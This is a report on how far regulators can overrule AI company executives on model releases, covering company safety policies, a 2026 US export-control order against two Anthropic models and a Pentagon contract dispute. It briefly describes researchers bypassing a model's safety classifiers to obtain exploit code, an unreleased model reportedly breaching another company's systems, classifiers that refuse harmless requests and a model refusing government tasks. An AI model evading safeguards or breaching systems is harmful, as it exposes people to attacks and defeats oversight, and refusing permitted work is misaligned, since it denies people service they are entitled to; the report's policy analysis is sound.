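# Whether regulators can override an AI company's chief executive on safety and deployment

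## Who decides on releasing an AI model, and what counts as being overruled

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Since 2023 these companies have written their own rules for how they test such models, what safeguards they add and when they release them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. This report calls them all "safety programmes". The company's executives, often the chief executive personally, usually make the final decision to release a model.

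Public authorities can override a company's decision to release a model, but only where a law gives them a power that covers it. A company's safety programme is private policy, so following it does not protect the company from an export-control order, a privacy regulator's ban or a court injunction. The programme's existence alone does not give a regulator any power either. A regulator that thinks a release reckless needs a statute that covers some part of the decision, such as the release itself, personal data, exports or advertising claims. Whether regulators can overrule a chief executive therefore depends on which power they have and what kind of decision is at issue.

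### Who has the last word inside the company

Delaware corporate law governs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Under that law, the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, and the chief executive acts on authority that the board has delegated. The board can narrow that authority, attach conditions to it or dismiss the executive. Companies set out how this delegation works for model releases in their safety programmes, some much more plainly than others.

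Anthropic is the most explicit about who decides. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, bases the decision on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and its reasons for proceeding. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards.

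There is one exception. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers when it has heavily redacted a report on a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, or when the trust asks for a review, but these reviewers can only comment, not vote.

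OpenAI separates advice, decisions and oversight. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards that a model needs before deployment. "OpenAI Leadership", which includes the chief executive, can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (the company's own use of a model it has not released to customers) and another before external deployment. It is less strict about who must take part, saying that staff "may" review their determinations with the advisory group, under the committee's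 oversight.

OpenAI has a second chain of responsibility in the EU. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework makes a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and has that subsidiary's board oversee their risks. A European regulator therefore has a local company to deal with, even when the decision to release a model was made in San Francisco.

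Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows external releases, and high-risk uses inside Google, only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. Its governance section, new in the April 2026 version, is three sentences long and names no person or committee. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin", which seems fair. Google (2026) gives more detail in its update on AI responsibility, according to which a forum called Launch Review approves the laboratory's model releases and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors complements it. The framework does not specify whether the chief executive of Google DeepMind, or of Google, can reverse that forum's decisions.

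### Programmes that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework" and deals with further legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI similarly separates its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, from the governance framework it wrote for regulators. The distinction matters because a company can change its voluntary document whenever it likes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, without needing the agreement of any outside authority. The company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

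Anthropic has used this freedom often, issuing nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards. It made some of the revisions in response to its own slips. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) recorded that it had once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version set the interval at six months, which the company said would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. The change may well be sensible, but a company under a statutory deadline could not have made it for itself.

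The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers had reasonably taken this commitment as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

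*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds a second reason the company gave. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

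Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old pledge would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. But they had already doubted that the company would really pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise nobody would keep. Existing protections stayed in place. The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. However, Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead, and the commitment lapses once it no longer believes it does.

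OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model rated "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything rated above "medium". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, this time with tougher safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* linked the announcement to a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model and to worries about the hacking abilities of another model, Astra, though the company described a wider tightening of standards.

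The programmes are still useful because they commit companies to tests, produce records and give employees written commitments to cite. Laws in California, New York and the EU have also begun to attach legal duties to documents of this type. But a pledge that only the company itself can enforce is a poor guide to what it will do when keeping the pledge becomes expensive.

### Formal and practical power

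The board can legally stop the chief executive, but OpenAI's dispute of November 2023 is the usual example of why that legal right may not be enough. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board clearly had the authority to do so, but most of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered Altman a job. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

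The directors had the formal power to decide but could not enforce their decision, because the staff and funders OpenAI needed opposed it. A public authority that works through a board has the same weakness. An order addressed to the company and backed by penalties depends less on whether engineers would follow an executive who left.

### Six kinds of override

An override is an act by a public authority that settles a deployment or safety question regardless of what the chief executive wants. This excludes even forceful advice, as well as restraint that a company chooses for itself. OpenAI says it made its own decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so by that account the decision was not an override. Overrides fall into six kinds.

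1. Blocking a release. The authority forbids the launch or withholds a permission that the law requires. The company keeps the model and, unless the order covers internal deployment too, can go on using it.
2. Forcing a withdrawal. The company already offers the model and has to take it down, as happened in June 2026 when a US export-control order took two Anthropic models offline. This works best on a service that the company runs on its own or rented computers. It works badly once outsiders hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working model, since anyone with a copy can run it.
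3. Changing the terms of use. The model stays available, but with an age check, a stronger filter or a shorter list of permitted customers. The change can also go the other way and strip out a restriction that the company wanted.
4. Closing one market. A national regulator bars the service on its own territory and the executive's decision stands everywhere else.
5. Penalising afterwards. The release goes ahead and a fine or a damages award follows. Strictly, this overrides nothing at the time. It belongs on the list because a large enough penalty, or a credible threat of one, can settle the next decision in advance.
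6. Acting on the board or the executive. The authority leaves the model alone and changes who decides about it, for example by removing an officer or by making a corporate restructuring conditional on new powers for a safety committee.

The boundaries are blurred. A rule that closes one market can lead a company to withdraw everywhere if it cannot reliably tell its customers apart. A threatened fine can lead to a "voluntary" change of terms within days, and it then takes some care to determine whether the authority or the executive made the decision.

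It also matters which side is more cautious. Most writing on AI regulation assumes that the state wants to stop something a company wants to do, but a company may also refuse certain uses of its model that a government, often as a customer, wants. The two cases raise different legal problems. A prohibition requires the company only to refrain, and officials can check fairly easily whether a public service is still running. An order to supply a model, or to remove its safeguards, requires engineers to retrain or reconfigure the system, and they may do it slowly or quit. A less cautious government may therefore find it easier to punish the refusal, by taking its business elsewhere or telling its contractors to do so, than to make the company comply. A cautious regulator can also draw on the company's safety programme for evidence and ready-made thresholds, whereas an impatient government customer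 will see the programme as the obstacle.

### Four questions to ask of any power

The first question about any power to overrule a company is what triggers it. Some powers require proof of harm, while others apply once a model crosses a technical threshold, a document is missing or an official makes a finding about national security. A demanding trigger may make a power useless against a model that nobody has used yet, but a vague one makes the power easier to abuse.

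A company can release a model on the day its executives approve it. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a report that the company may already have acted on. If an authority needs a year to reach a decision, the model will nearly always be in use by then, and the company may well have released its successor.

It is harder to tell from a statute how far an order reaches. An order may bind one product, one company or everyone who holds a copy of the weights, in one country or in many. It may cover sale to the public but not internal deployment. That gap matters more now that companies use unreleased models for their own research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both require some review before certain internal uses, but a regulator cannot rely on a company's review of itself.

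Finally, a court, a legislature or a superior official may be able to review the authority's decision, though in some national security matters hardly anyone can. The timing of that review can matter more than its outcome. A judge may suspend the order while the case runs, which keeps the model on sale. Otherwise the model stays offline, perhaps for most of its commercial life, even if the company eventually wins.

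## The 2026 export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting who could use its two newest models, and within hours the company switched both off for all customers worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time a government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is also an unusually clear example of a government overriding a company's executives, because they had already approved the release and complied even though they thought the government's reasons were poor.

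### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it mattered a great deal that Fable 5's safeguards worked.

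An important part of those safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to refuse many harmless requests too. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute were among the outsiders who tested the safeguards before launch. None of the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a single bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

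Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a more limited bypass. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request. According to the company, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a single narrow bypass.

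The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The press reported a 90-minute deadline, but Anthropic has said only that the order took effect immediately. The company disabled both models that evening and left its older ones running.

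### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not cover US citizens or permanent residents, but they lost Fable 5 too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign traffic would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and an internet address shows only a user's approximate location. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used the models to keep them running.

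The Commerce Department used an export law to get two Anthropic models withdrawn worldwide, without claiming any power to take a product off the American market. The same method would work against almost any online service that does not verify its customers' citizenship. A developer that did verify it could have kept serving Americans that Friday night.

The order also restricted internal deployment, but only for Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Rozenshtein noted that this could keep some of the researchers who might repair the safeguards from accessing the model.

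### How the letter worked

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Neither Anthropic model had faced any export restriction before 12 June.

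BIS can change that for one company without writing a general rule by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters typically concerned sales to specific customers and often came before a broader public restriction. Such a letter is not formally a ban, but the department can delay granting the licence.

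Lutnick relied on two provisions, set out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

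Export controls also cover people inside the United States, through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who gives controlled designs to a colleague on a work visa may therefore need a licence, even though nothing has crossed a border. If the rule were applied to Fable 5, answering a question from a German student in Boston would count as an export to Germany.

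The provisions fit the order rather loosely. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. They also say that a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose, has no precedent. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

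### Whether using a model exports it

A user of Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. The order is lawful as written only if something in that exchange counts as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three candidates: the model weights, access to the model, and the model's answers.

The weights are the easy case because anyone with a copy can run the model, so giving them to a foreign national probably releases technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have covered some of Anthropic's foreign employees without affecting the public service.

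BIS's own past advice weighs against treating access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export unless the user also receives technology or source code. It reasoned that a provider of rented computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A rule BIS issued in 2016 points the same way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on it to argue that a release has to reveal the technology, and that a brief look at an item, or potential access to it, does not necessarily do so. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or source code.

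An agency can revise its own advice, so the opinions do not settle the question. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, also makes the government's position harder to defend. The bill would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology, and BIS had pressed for it. If BIS already had that authority, it is not obvious why it needed the bill. Still, legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt, and a bill that has cleared one chamber is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant in 2018.

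Commerce's most promising reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. Access on a large enough scale leaks some of what the weights contain, and one could argue that it amounts to a slow release of the model.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can, with enough work, recover something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a chat session should not count as a deemed export just because it could be used for distillation.

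The analogy is good but doesn't settle the argument, because the regulations explicitly exclude object code and contain no equivalent exclusion for AI models. The exclusion also matters only for people inside the United States, since sending object code abroad can still be an ordinary export. Scale may be a better objection to the distillation argument. Copying a model through its answers takes a very large number of queries, which would justify limits on bulk use or on customers linked to particular laboratories, but is a strange reason to cut off individual users such as a nurse in Toronto.

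The remaining candidate is the answers themselves, which avoid the problem over "release" because each one reaches the user. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. This theory is plausible for working attack code, but it does not match the letter, which named the two models rather than any class of answers and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Nearly everything people ask a general-purpose model is unrelated to such items. Banning all use because some future answer might qualify brings back the problem of potential access, as the Harvard essay observes. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop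 the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on how serious the Amazon bypass was, which the two sides dispute.

Another objection comes from free-speech law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and a customer who sued over the order argued that Fable 5 and its outputs qualify. But Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act, which has no such limit. The export regulations have a related exception for software that is already widely available, and the Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on it. However, the public could only use Fable 5, never download it, so a challenger would have to argue that providing access counts as distribution. The rest of the challenge depends on denying that, and although lawyers can plead both positions in the alternative, a court is unlikely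 to accept both.

It is not clear that other powers would have served Commerce better. The Treasury's sanctions office already restricts certain cloud services to Russia, but it acts under the emergency-powers statute, which carries the informational-materials limit, and it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, called the legal authority plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, called it "novel and uncertain", which seems more accurate. The legal theory holds for model weights and might hold for some answers. It is weakest for routine access by ordinary users, where the order had nearly all its effect.

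### The argument over the merits

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order met none of those conditions. It also thought the finding was far too small to justify recalling a product, and argued that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, no frontier company could release anything.

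Later tests gave Anthropic more evidence for its case. The company reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its product back, but the results are specific enough for a competent outsider to check.

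Sacks considered the same finding grave. He described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable, called the order a reluctant last resort, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. His position has some merit even on the company's account of the facts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Officials who learn that someone has bypassed part of those safeguards may reasonably not want to wait to find out how much more the method can bypass.

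Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave the fullest official defence of the order a month later, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing (S&P Global, 2026). Members asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was the job of another part of Commerce and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the department.

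His answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI formed its view after 12 June, or if it thinks that extraordinarily strong safeguards are still not strong enough for this model. But this account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, and without a published assessment outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

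Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts don't prove why Lutnick signed the letter. But the letter was private and gave no reasons, and without a published standard, his department cannot easily show that it applied one.

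### The way back

Commerce reversed itself in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes some sense if the worry is where a model ends up, because the approved users were known American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. For those few days the government, not Anthropic, decided who could use Mythos 5. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners without any such order.

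On 30 June Commerce withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it had gone dark. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Reuters saw his letter, and according to the account carried by DW Anthropic had agreed to

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
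- report malicious activity to the government.

According to Anthropic's more detailed post, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. For future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give designated officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and share its threat reports before publishing them. It offered research teams and computing power for joint work, and said it would help develop a voluntary industry-wide security standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much new ability a bypass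 gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. If both sides had accepted such a scale in early June, they would at least have had a common way to rate the Amazon finding.

Some of these commitments built on testing that Anthropic already did with the government, and the company may well have offered much of it anyway. But Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, including promises about future models that no statute required. The order began with a bypass of one product, and it ended up giving officials a regular role in the preparation of later ones.

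In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, given that President Trump's June executive order on AI had set up only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

### Questions from Congress and a suit that ended early

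Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model before the formal order. They also asked what it would take to lift the restriction and who would decide.

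Their sharpest question was whether Commerce had followed the procedure in § 4817(b)(2)(B), and if not, on what basis it had skipped it. That part of the emerging-technology provision requires consultation between agencies and a public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. Kessler gave a partial answer in his July testimony. He said there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That answer is reasonable if the order rests on § 744.22 alone, but much weaker if the order also needs § 4817, which Lutnick cited and which has its own process.

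While Anthropic kept negotiating, one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a US company that builds tools for litigators, employs Canadian software developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to set aside the order, arguing that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers statute. Legion said it had instantly lost its developers' main tool and could never recover the lost ground, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

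No judge has ruled on whether the order was legal. Commerce withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. A company in Anthropic's position has good reasons not to sue. A suit takes months while the product loses customers every day, and the defendant would be the same department that has to grant the licence.

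### What Commerce has done with the power since

In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule on remote access, but it covers hardware. Since 19 November, the rule has required a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and certain other countries. It also gives BIS a new power to tell individual companies that they need a licence for such uses, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority under the 2018 Act and a significant exception to its earlier advice on cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal.

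The rule gives the June theory some indirect support, since BIS has now said in a published regulation that remote use can matter under export law. But its duties apply to chips and servers that are subject to US export rules, and a Fable 5 user never holds any. The rule also formally removes the control-list entry for model weights, which the Biden administration had added in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Mayer Brown had suggested in June that Commerce could use a holding category on the same list to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, which would at least let other developers know whether their models meet them.

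No second is-informed letter about an AI model seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Commerce does not publish these letters. The June letter became public because Anthropic announced it the same evening, when it had to explain to customers why two products were suddenly unavailable. A company that received such a letter before launching a model would have no outage to explain, so the public might not learn of it.

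## Exclusion from government contracts and compelled supply

The Commerce Department's June order restricted two models that Anthropic wanted to sell. Earlier in 2026, by contrast, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not permit two uses. The department responded by excluding Anthropic's products from its work. This has made the refusal expensive, but Anthropic does not appear to have dropped either restriction.

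### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model.

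At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar clause compulsory in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept these two limits.

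Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

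Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about any planned operation than about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In Washington, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon that addressed this point. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises its argument that a supplier that can withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

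That is a reasonable worry for a military buyer. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. No commander would want to depend on that call. The worry justifies buying from another company, which Amodei had offered to make easy, but it is a weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

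### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to a declaration by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would allow the government to exclude its products from certain systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

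Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to make the designation, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

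Afterwards, on 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

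Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. The federal trial court in San Francisco heard the case about 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the challenge to the two social media posts. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction over designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, codified at 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

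### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Both statutes define the risk as something a person might do to a product or system, but they describe the person and the act differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of enactment | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
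| Ruling on Anthropic | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | A D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the older definition, because a company that openly enforces a contract term is not an adversary subverting a system. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the statute, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems but does not let him bar defence contractors from all dealings with that supplier. He had also skipped required steps. The law allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the record contained no discussion of such measures.

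Michael's memorandum also wrongly warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. But it conceded that this was equally true of any opaque AI model, so only the government's lack of trust in Anthropic distinguished the company from its competitors.

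In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. They read "manipulate" in its neutral sense, to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and decided that the newer statute's definition depends on what a company does and does not require a bad motive. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the Pentagon considered necessary.

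They said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the older law. The rulings are therefore compatible on the meaning of the two statutes, but harder to reconcile on the facts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push software updates and on past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. Judge Lin had accepted evidence that Claude cannot receive updates as ordinary software does. The refusals she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

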